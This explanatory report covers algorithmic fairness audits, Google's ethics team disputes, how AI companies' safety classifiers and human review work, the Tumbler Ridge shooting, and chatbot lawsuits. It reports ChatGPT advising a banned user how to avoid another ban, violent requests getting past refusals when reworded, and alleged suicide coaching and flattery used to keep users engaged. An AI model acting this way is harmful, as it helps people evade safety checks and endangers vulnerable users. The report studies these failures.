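Suppose the tool rates two groups of 1,000 people each. The base rate of reoffending is 50% in the first group and 20% in the second. In both, the tool misses 30% of reoffenders (FNR 0.3), and 70% of the people it rates high risk reoffend (PPV 0.7).

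In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool rates 350 of them high risk. Those 350 must make up 70% of everyone rated high risk, so the tool rated 500 people high risk, 150 of them wrongly. The other 500 people in the group don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is 150 out of 500, or 30%. In the second group, 200 people reoffend and the tool rates 140 of them high risk. By the same calculation, it rated 200 people high risk, 60 of them wrongly. Since 800 people in this group don't reoffend, the false positive rate is 60 out of 800, or 7.5%. Someone who doesn't reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be rated high risk in the first group as in the second, although the tool has no setting that treats the groups differently.

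The tool could instead be set to have equal error rates, say 30% of each kind in both groups. In the second group, it would then correctly rate 140 reoffenders as high risk and wrongly rate 240 other people as high risk. A high-risk rating would mean a 70% chance of reoffending in the first group but only 37% in the second, so a judge would need to know a defendant's group to interpret the rating. The tool could have both equal error rates and ratings that mean the same thing in each group only if it predicted perfectly or both groups reoffended at the same rate.

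In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so COMPAS scores could not have meant the same thing for both groups and also had equal error rates. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found that ProPublica had included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorted the figures in the table's third row, which the developer relied on, but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

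The equation doesn't prove the developer right. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone rated high risk a longer penalty. If that penalty is 100 days longer, then with ProPublica's error rates, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants serve about 21 more days on average than white defendants. She calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. The choice between the definitions depends on what the score is used for. For example, a false positive would hardly matter if a high score led to help finding a job instead of jail.

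ProPublica and the developer both measured reoffending by counting arrests, but many crimes never lead to one. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, they will arrest more of the people there who break the law, and the higher rearrest rate among Black defendants will partly reflect policing. A tool could then predict arrests equally well for Black and white defendants and still reproduce the bias in policing. This is a strong objection to relying on the developer's test alone, although arrest records can't show how large the effect is.

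Some critics would rather courts did not use such scores at all. ProPublica calculated that COMPAS ranked the risk of two random defendants in the right order only 63.6% of the time, while the developer's own study found 68%. But judges without a score also make predictions, and ProPublica did not test whether they do better.

### A conference, research institutes and company teams

At least two other research teams reached conclusions similar to Chouldechova's at about the same time, and a field was forming around such problems. *Gender Shades* appeared in 2018 at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, now called FAccT, where computer scientists meet lawyers and social scientists. The conference gave bias researchers a place to publish work that might previously have seemed too political for technical conferences or too technical for sociology journals.

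New organisations took the work beyond universities. Data & Society, a research institute in New York founded by the scholar danah boyd, was already studying the social effects of data-driven technology by the time of the COMPAS dispute. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute in 2017 to study AI and to influence policy. Buolamwini started the Algorithmic Justice League, which combines audits with campaigning and art, so she and her colleagues could use the error rates from an audit as evidence for legislators, in a video or in a demand to a company.

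The companies also wanted this expertise. Google sponsored the field's conferences, gave grants and hired some of its best-known researchers. Microsoft set up a committee on AI ethics in March 2018. Luca Belli co-founded a team at Twitter in 2017 that became Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability, or META. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026), he recalls that social media companies were realising then that their products might harm society, and started giving outside researchers access to internal data.

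Twitter's team could test systems that outsiders could only observe. In 2021 it published an audit of the software that cropped pictures in users' feeds. The software had tended to keep women in the frame over men and, by a smaller margin, white people over Black people. Twitter largely stopped using it. But the team depended on the company's support, and Twitter cut the team in the layoffs after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022.

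Simonite points out that in chemicals or mining, independent experts distrust company-funded research on toxicity or pollution. In AI ethics, however, company researchers were central. They had access to the systems and data, but their employers could decide what they published.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

That arrangement broke down at Google in 2020. By then Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the company's Ethical AI team. Gebru was working with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and four others on a paper called "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" It was about large language models, the type of AI behind today's chatbots. Google was already using these models in its search engine.

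MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises a draft that Bender shared. Gebru, Bender and their colleagues described four main risks:

- Training the models used a lot of electricity and money. The benefits went mainly to wealthy organisations, while climate change would hit poor communities hardest.
- The models learned from more text than anyone could check, including racist and sexist text, and reflected the language of countries with the most internet access.
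- The pursuit of bigger models drew effort away from smaller, carefully chosen data sets and from research into machines that might understand language.
- Fluent text could fool people. The draft also gave an example of a machine's honest mistake: in 2017 Facebook mistranslated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and police arrested him.

The title reflects a further, still disputed claim that such models imitate language without understanding it. The draft mostly reviewed existing research and had 128 references. Simonite reports that many AI researchers who read it during the row found it neither controversial nor remarkable, which makes Google's reaction harder to explain.

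### Timnit Gebru's departure

In late November Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, gave Gebru about a week to withdraw the paper or take the names of its Google authors off it. Kacholia had told Gebru's manager to read Gebru a document listing criticisms of the paper, but not to send it to her. According to Gebru's notes, the document called the paper too bleak and said Google had engineered its own models to avoid the problems the paper described. Gebru wrote a six-page reply and asked how she could revise the paper.

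When Kacholia again asked for a withdrawal, Gebru sent two emails. In one, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise, she would leave after making sure her team would be stable. In the other, to a mailing list for women in the research division, she accused Google of silencing marginalised people and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference.

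Kacholia replied that Google could not agree to the conditions, and that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." She also said that parts of the email to the mailing list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. On 2 December 2020 Gebru announced that the company had fired her.

Google says she resigned. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints an email in which Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, told staff that the company had accepted her decision to leave. He said that reviewers received the paper only a day before its deadline, though Google required two weeks, and that it had gone to the conference before they responded. He also said it left out newer research on making models more efficient and less biased.

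Gebru said she had told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. She said people whose names she could not learn then ordered her to retract it, with no chance to discuss it. She blamed racism and sexism as well as censorship.

Some of these claims are compatible. Dean acknowledged that someone at Google had approved the paper for submission, so the dispute is over whether the approval followed the rules. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of their literature reviews. His experience suggests that Google judged this paper by an unusual standard, though it may not be typical. Gebru had said she would leave if Google refused her terms, but Google chose the date and cited her conduct as a reason,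 which makes her departure closer to a dismissal than Dean's email suggests. The emails don't establish why Google's managers objected to the paper.

Within days, more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a protest letter. Bender worried that other company researchers would avoid awkward subjects.

### Margaret Mitchell and the founding of DAIR

Mitchell believed that discrimination had contributed to Gebru's removal. According to Simonite's sources, she wrote a program to search her work email for notes she had kept about alleged discrimination. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. The company told Axios that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). Mitchell said most of the allegations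 were news to her, KTVZ reported in *Google is trying to end the controversy over its Ethical AI team*.

Companies have good reasons to stop employees from copying private data, but Google had now removed both leaders of its Ethical AI team in less than three months. Researchers elsewhere had to consider whether they could criticise an employer's main product and keep their jobs.

On 2 December 2021, a year after her departure from Google, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with money from charitable foundations. In *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute On Anniversary of Ouster* (2021), DAIR promised research rooted in the communities that AI affects and free from the influence of large technology companies. Its researchers were free to publish, but they lacked the access to internal systems that they would have had at Google.

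### What the groups do in 2026

Much of the groups' recent work is about who builds and pays for AI, rather than error rates. AI Now has concentrated on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run the models. In April 2026 it released a toolkit of state and local policies for stopping what the institute calls "rampant" expansion (AI Now Institute publications list). That month Finn (2026) gave a presentation for AI Now, *The Data Center Storm*, which explained to local campaigners what was driving the construction and how people were resisting it. The institute is also compiling a database of US data centre developers and the private equity firms behind them. Data & Society (2026) addresses the economics of the boom, citing warnings of an AI investment bubble and arguing that data centres are not the future of American prosperity.

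This is very different from *Gender Shades*, but the reason is practical. Campaigners have no right to inspect a company's model, but they can attend planning meetings and vote for the officials who decide whether the company can build.

DAIR works with people whose labour AI depends on. It helped launch the Data Labelers Association, which brings together workers in Kenya to campaign for better conditions and mental health support. It also works on AI for languages that large companies serve badly, and involves local speakers in the design. The Algorithmic Justice League still promotes a proposal for a US federal office for face recognition, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration.

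These groups now also comment on AI safety. In November 2026 Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, contrasted real safety concerns with "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and recommended the risk-assessment methods that engineers already use in other fields.

### How researchers audit language models

Chatbots are harder to audit than software that labels faces. Belli notes that researchers can study a social media algorithm by collecting the public posts it shows people, while only the user and the company can see a chatbot's conversation. Outside researchers may have to ask users to donate their conversations. Companies can also withdraw access they gave voluntarily, as Meta did in 2024 when it closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow posts on Facebook and Instagram.

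Researchers can still give a model invented or anonymised cases and change one detail at a time. In 2025 Omar and colleagues published a large audit of this kind in *Nature Medicine*. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic. Each case appeared in 32 versions with the same medical details. One version did not describe the patient's background, and the other 31 added labels such as race, income, housing or sexual orientation. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers about matters such as how urgent the case was and which tests to order.

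The labels changed the models' advice. The models recommended advanced scans, such as CT or MRI, more often for patients labelled high-income than for those labelled low- or middle-income. For some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors considered necessary. Although the audit did not measure what happened to patients, and newer models may behave differently, it shows a weakness that an average accuracy score could hide.

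Changing only the label also avoids part of the COMPAS problem, because the auditor compares two versions of the same case instead of groups with different base rates. The auditor still has to decide which differences are unfair, since a doctor might sensibly change a treatment plan for a patient with nowhere to live. It is difficult to think of a medical reason for an income label to change who gets a scan.

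## How trust and safety teams work at AI companies

A company that runs a chatbot can test it with invented cases, as outside auditors can, but it can also read real conversations, change how the model answers and close users' accounts. At Anthropic, the Safeguards team does this work. It includes policy writers, engineers, data scientists and investigators. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has similar teams.

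### One harmful request

A man might ask a chatbot to work out his former wife's daily routine from her social media posts, then ask a few messages later what he should bring to make her sorry she left. Anthropic and OpenAI describe much the same series of defences against such a user, starting long before he types anything.

Anthropic's Safeguards team writes the usage policy that the company enforces. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the team considers how likely a misuse is and how much physical, psychological, economic or social harm it could do. A flat ban on working out somebody's movements would be a bad rule, because a woman hiding from a violent husband might paste her own posts into Claude to find out what he could learn from them.

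Safeguards then tells the teams that train Claude how the model should behave in such cases. If tests find bad answers, those teams can change the reward model (a program that scores answers during training) or the system prompt (standing instructions the company adds to a conversation). For questions about self-harm, Anthropic took advice from ThroughLine, an online crisis-support organisation, because it did not want Claude simply to refuse to talk. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions that would help someone commit violence, but to discuss violence for factual or preventive reasons.

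Before release, outside experts in subjects such as terrorism, child safety and mental health suggest what could go wrong, and Safeguards tries difficult prompts on the model. Some tests run over many messages, which matters here because the man's first question looks innocent on its own. Other Claude models grade most of the answers, and people check the grading. When tests showed that a tool that lets Claude operate a computer could help people send spam, Anthropic built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts before launching it.

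Classifiers check conversations as they happen. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, and several can run at once, each looking for one kind of harm. For images, Anthropic and OpenAI both compare hashes, short codes computed from a file, with lists of hashes for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). This finds copies of known images but not new ones. To detect new ones, OpenAI also uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025).

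If a classifier flags the man's second question, the software can add instructions to the system prompt to steer Claude towards a safer answer. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop Claude from answering at all. OpenAI can send a sensitive part of a conversation to a different model.

The software may also flag the account for human review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says trained staff look at the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour, because a classifier can miss a user's intent. The reviewer can dismiss the flag if the man has spent three weeks drafting a crime novel, or ban him and pass the case on for a deeper investigation if he has been asking where to buy a knife. OpenAI also tries to close a banned person's other accounts. Users can appeal, and OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists milder penalties, such as warnings and limits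 on sharing.

At the last stage, OpenAI's staff assess the danger against set criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. The staff notify the police if they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

Some abuse is visible only across many conversations. For example, ten thousand requests for cheerful comments about a politician might be a fake-account campaign, even though each request breaks no rule by itself. Anthropic's software summarises individual conversations and then looks for patterns in the summaries. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how investigators try to work out who is behind such activity, ban the accounts and use what they learn to improve the classifiers. They sometimes share their findings with governments.

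### What differs from moderating posts

Social media moderators decide what to do about content that users wrote. When a chatbot drafts a threat, the company's own product wrote it, so the company can less easily present itself as a mere host. OpenAI also has more control over what ChatGPT writes than Facebook has over what its users post, because it can retrain the model, and one correction may improve the answers that millions of people get. But speed matters more than it does on social media, because deleting a dangerous answer does little good once the user has read it.

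Conversations with a chatbot are also private. On a social network, people who see a post can report it, but the former wife in the example can't report a conversation she knows nothing about. Only the man himself could report it. The company therefore has to rely on its own software to find most abuse.

Human review also intrudes on users' privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and fantasies, and most don't expect a stranger to read what they write. OpenAI says it limits what reviewers can see and holds them to confidentiality rules. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that one woman who worked on a review team felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. The investigation also describes a tiny group unable to keep up with millions of messages.

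### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier can flag more conversations than a review team can handle. If a company's users have a billion conversations in a week and 10,000 of them are dangerous, a classifier that catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would catch 9,900 and miss 100. It would also flag about a million harmless conversations, so only about 1% of its flags would be right. At five minutes per flag, the company would need more than 2,000 full-time reviewers.

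A classifier usually produces a score, and staff choose the threshold above which the software flags a conversation. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the software miss more of the dangerous conversations. The figures below are invented, like those above, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Dangerous conversations caught | Dangerous conversations missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
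| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 9,900 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Medium | 8,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 7% |
| High | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 33% |

A second check greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose a slower, more thorough model rereads everything flagged at the low threshold and passes 95% of the dangerous conversations and 1% of the harmless ones on to reviewers. Reviewers would get about 9,400 dangerous conversations and 10,000 harmless ones, so nearly half of the flags would be right. This assumes that the two models make different mistakes, but both may wrongly flag a realistic scene from a thriller.

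The right threshold also depends on what a flag leads to. If a flag only makes the model answer more cautiously, a company can accept a million false positives, because each one barely affects the user. The threshold for calling the police has to be much higher, because a false positive could send officers to an innocent person's home.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The victims were the shooter's mother and 11-year-old brother, who died at home, and five students and an educator at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

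OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the company's actions in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI's automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police, because the company saw no "credible and imminent planning".

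The Standard, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen staff debated that decision, and that some of them saw signs of real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it. According to one of the lawsuits that followed, the system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" (OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026)). The software had therefore found the right account and people had read it, so the failure came at the last stage, when OpenAI's leaders applied the threshold for telling the police.

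After the ban, the shooter opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who opened new accounts failed to detect it. The company discovered the account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had begun changing its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". Under the newer version, staff can refer a case even if the user has not discussed a target, a method and a time. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if staff found it today. She did not say whether staff had reviewed accounts banned under the older criteria. If the company had relaxed its criteria before February, reviewing recent bans for violence might have alerted the police to this user in time.

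OpenAI promised Canada that it would give the country's police a direct contact, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds in its automated systems. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Much more became public in September, when Mark Follman of the magazine Mother Jones reported on the conversations after reading large parts of them. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, summarises what Follman found in the second account. The user told ChatGPT about the ban, and the chatbot explained the reason for it and suggested how to avoid another. ChatGPT sometimes refused violent requests, but the user often got an answer by repeating or rewording them. A user who mentions an earlier ban is nearly admitting to evading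 it, which is about as clear a signal as a detection system could get. OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions, including whether its systems had ever flagged the second account.

A further media report in November alleged that ChatGPT had also advised the shooter on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*).

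### The case against telling the police more often

OpenAI first defended its decision by arguing that "over-enforcement", or reporting too many people, could distress young users and invade their privacy (MobileSyrup, 2026).

The risk of false alarms is a serious argument against reporting users to the police for describing shootings. Many people describe shootings to a chatbot, including novelists, gamers and teenagers frightened by the news. If one in 500 users who did so at length went on to attack somebody, police would have to visit 499 harmless people for each attacker. Some of the 499 would be mentally ill, and a visit from armed officers can end badly. Others might stop confiding in the chatbot, which could then no longer steer them towards help.

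The argument is strongest against automatic reports, though. By the time a dozen employees are debating a case, they have already read the user's private messages and only have to decide whether somebody better placed should see them too. A local police officer may be able to find out whether there are guns in the house, which OpenAI can't. If the company only bans the user, it alerts nobody outside to the danger and may also lose its ability to see what the user is doing.

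OpenAI has some options between a ban and a call to the police. If it detects acute distress in a child, it can alert parents who have linked their account to the child's. In April 2026 it announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact for similar alerts. Both options depend on the user having set them up beforehand.

OpenAI has since made its rules stricter. In autumn 2026 it said ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which a user seemed fixated on violence, and that the company might pause an account after several such chats (Reuters, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, 2026). ChatGPT will also stop giving teenagers practical details about weapons, even if they show no sign of violent intent, so teenagers who hunt will lose some answers too.

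OpenAI also disclosed that it had referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Without earlier figures, or the number of cases reviewers considered, outsiders can't tell how much difference the new criteria made. As a rough comparison, governments made 794 requests for OpenAI users' data in the first half of 2026. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027, which would be more useful if they showed how many referrals the police considered worth following up.

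Anthropic has disclosed less about when it contacts the police. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), the company voluntarily reported two users, including one who had allegedly threatened its chief executive, within six weeks in late 2026 and had published no threshold for doing so.

American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, but they mostly use their own criteria to decide which threats of violence to report. Van Dort calls for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats in *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general has asked the Canadian government to change the Criminal Code so that someone is accountable for what AI does (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

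### Users in distress

Despair is much more common among users than credible plans for a massacre, which are rare. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week.

The estimate depends on how OpenAI defines and detects such signs. If the true share were 0.10%, the number would be 800,000. The estimate also doesn't show whether ChatGPT helped these people or made them worse, since many were presumably suicidal before they opened it.

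Even a perfect classifier would therefore raise over a million correct alarms every week, far more than a small team could read, so the model itself has to respond well to most of these users. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct them to a crisis line and encourage them to talk to someone they trust. More recently, the company has given the model short safety summaries so that it can take account of earlier warning signs. OpenAI reports that on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, this improved safe responses by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in those involving suicide and self-harm. These figures come from the company's own tests, which can't measure how real users fared afterwards.

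OpenAI's investigators used to search for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological crisis, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The first three were familiar from social media, and in each of them someone uses the service to hurt someone else. There is no such abuser to ban when a long conversation with a chatbot deepens a lonely man's delusions. Such cases have since led to lawsuits, including some from families of people who died by suicide.

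### How to read child-safety counts

Companies in the United States report suspected child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. NCMEC reviews the reports and passes them to the police. OpenAI sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026 it sent 126,597, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

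The more than hundredfold rise in OpenAI's reports does not show that abuse on its services rose by the same amount. OpenAI explains that it may send several reports about one user or picture, and it also counts follow-up reports with new information about serious cases. Many reports concern pictures that people uploaded rather than ones an OpenAI model made. The total also rises when a service gains users, allows more image uploads or improves its detection. A company may report very little because it has very little abuse or because it is not looking for it.

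In November 2026 OpenAI announced a tool for detecting CSAM, along with guidance for developers and support for police investigators (*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). If other companies adopt the tool, their counts of CSAM will probably rise even if abuse does not.

NCMEC's own figures for AI need similar care. It received 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and first published a total of 1.5 million for 2025, a 22-fold increase. But NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* noted that Amazon AI Services had sent 1.1 million of these and that they contained no information anyone could act on. NCMEC later excluded Amazon's reports, leaving a total of more than 400,000, about six times the 2024 figure. The revised version breaks that total down as follows.

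| What the 2025 report concerned | Number of reports |
| --- | --- |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell how anyone used it | 200,000+ |
| Using AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, with no text prompt included | 145,000+ |
| Trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and text prompts | 30,000+ |
| CSAM that a company found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | 7,000+ |
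| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |

About half of the reports don't show what the AI did, and only around 7,000 clearly concern people who made or possessed AI-generated material. It would therefore be wrong to count the reports as 400,000 AI-generated abuse images.

The count can also miss AI-generated material. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent them had labelled just over 11,000. The reporting form had included an option to label material as AI-generated since October 2023.

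The number of identified children is much smaller but easier to interpret. NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM from 2024 and 2025. In many cases, the offender was someone in the child's life.

### Weapons and existential risk

Safeguards also tries to stop people from using Claude to make weapons capable of mass killing, which many existential-risk researchers rank among the most serious dangers. The team tests new models for bias and, with help from governments and private companies, for weapons risks, so its work covers some of the concerns of all three communities. Anthropic's published list of safety commitments covers loss of control and weapons as well as child safety, elections and discrimination.

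Work on preventing weapons misuse relies on much the same tools as other trust and safety work. In a recruitment post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, the company's head of Safeguards wrote that classifiers and similar detectors ran on every turn of every conversation with Claude Opus, then its most capable model. He called detection a hard problem, since a student's question about biology can closely resemble one from somebody planning an attack. Teams must again weigh false alarms against missed cases, but one missed case here could kill far more people, which justifies blocking more innocent questions.

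Some people doing this work learned it on older platforms. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, built the trust and safety organisation at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and previously worked on violent extremism at Google (RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*). The head of Safeguards came from Google DeepMind, where he worked on similar problems, and wrote that he was "really worried about the world" as AI grew more powerful. Two examples are too few to tell how typical this route is, but Klein's career suggests that experience of fighting fraud and extremism is useful to a company worried about catastrophe.

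Several readers who replied to the recruitment post were less sure that the job was the best way to reduce the chance of catastrophe. One argued that misuse is a smaller danger than misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. He added that Anthropic's classifiers can't stop anyone from using another company's model, a stolen one, or an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own computers. He estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind the best models.

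The head of Safeguards agreed that alignment was "super important", but said good safeguards at one company put pressure on others. Anthropic's actions had influenced him when he worked at Google DeepMind. Another reader thought the work might be valuable mainly because its methods, and the policies it encouraged, could later help against misaligned AI. That reader still recommended that most people worried about misalignment join Anthropic's alignment science team instead.

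## How campaign groups turn online harm into lawsuits and laws

OpenAI can change its safety rules at any time, but parents and campaign groups must persuade it to do so or get a court or legislature to force it. They usually start with evidence of harm, such as a dead child's chat logs or a test in which a chatbot gave dangerous advice to a tester posing as a teenager. Journalists report the evidence, a family sues or state attorneys general (the states' chief lawyers) write to the company, and legislators hold hearings and draft a bill. Companies often change the product before anyone orders them to.

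Campaigners turned harm from companion chatbots into lawsuits and laws in about two years. These chatbots act as a friend, lover or fictional character and can keep up a relationship over many conversations.

### The Character.AI lawsuits

Two former Google employees launched Character.AI in 2021. Its users chat with bots, often modelled on celebrities or fictional characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families then sued, alleging that the company's bots had sent their children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

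Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that stage and let most of Garcia's case continue. The company agreed to settle her case and four others in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death.

The company had already added pop-ups that directed users to mental health resources. In October 2025 it had also announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its bots, which no American law required. Those users could still make one-off stories and videos.

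In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and said it would look for a buyer. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's technology. Character.AI's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The company also faced competition from ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

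Bankruptcy generally pauses private lawsuits against a company, and a buyer can often take its assets free of old claims. Dozens of state attorneys general therefore told the court in Character.AI's bankruptcy that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and users' chat records. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that they did not oppose a sale in that filing but reserved the right to object later.

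### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for homework in 2024. According to his parents' complaint, as summarised by ArcaMax, he came to rely on it for emotional support and talked to it about his suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. According to a press release from the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which helps represent them, they also alleged that OpenAI had rushed out GPT-4o, the model he used, over the objections of its safety team.

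The Raines' lawyers argue that ChatGPT is a defective product. Under strict product liability, even a careful maker can owe damages for a dangerous defect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the Raines' argument that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. The theory suits a chatbot better than a social network, because the company's own model generated the words.

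OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot that his recurring suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint quoted selectively from his chats and that OpenAI had given the court the transcripts under seal.

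Adam's history makes it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused his death, since a jury would have to consider what might have happened without the chatbot. His history is a weaker defence against the claim that the product was defective, because OpenAI knows that many suicidal people use ChatGPT. The 100 referrals may help either side, because they show that ChatGPT directed him to help but also that it repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation.

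### The cases in late 2026

In February 2026 a California judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and put them on hold until the court assigned a trial judge (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raines' case. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side and warned them to work together without undue disagreement (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). Courts normally make these arrangements long before a trial.

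In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The same week, eight states sued OpenAI separately in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the eight complaints, which the same outside lawyers worked on.

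The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. They cite violence, suicide, delusions, bad medical advice and the collection of children's data without proper consent. They also say OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to keep people chatting. A state that sues over false advertising usually doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the Raines' case. It must still show that the company's claims were misleading, and OpenAI can point to many published warnings about its models' faults.

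The states can model new lawsuits on a recent success. In August 2026 Meta settled a suit in which California and 28 other states accused it of designing features to addict children. It agreed to pay up to $18 billion and strengthen its protections, according to the Associated Press's *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). But the states had sued in 2023, so children waited about three years for the settlement.

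### SB 243 and the vetoed bill

In September 2025 Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a US Senate subcommittee. That month California's attorney general told OpenAI he had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's effects on young people, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had announced controls that let parents link their accounts to a teenager's, and that Meta had changed how its chatbots respond to teenagers in distress.

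California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 on 13 October. The law, set out in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. An operator must:

- tell users that they are talking to a machine, if a reasonable person could think otherwise;
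- have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referrals to a crisis line;
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content;
- report each year from July 2027 how many crisis referrals it made.

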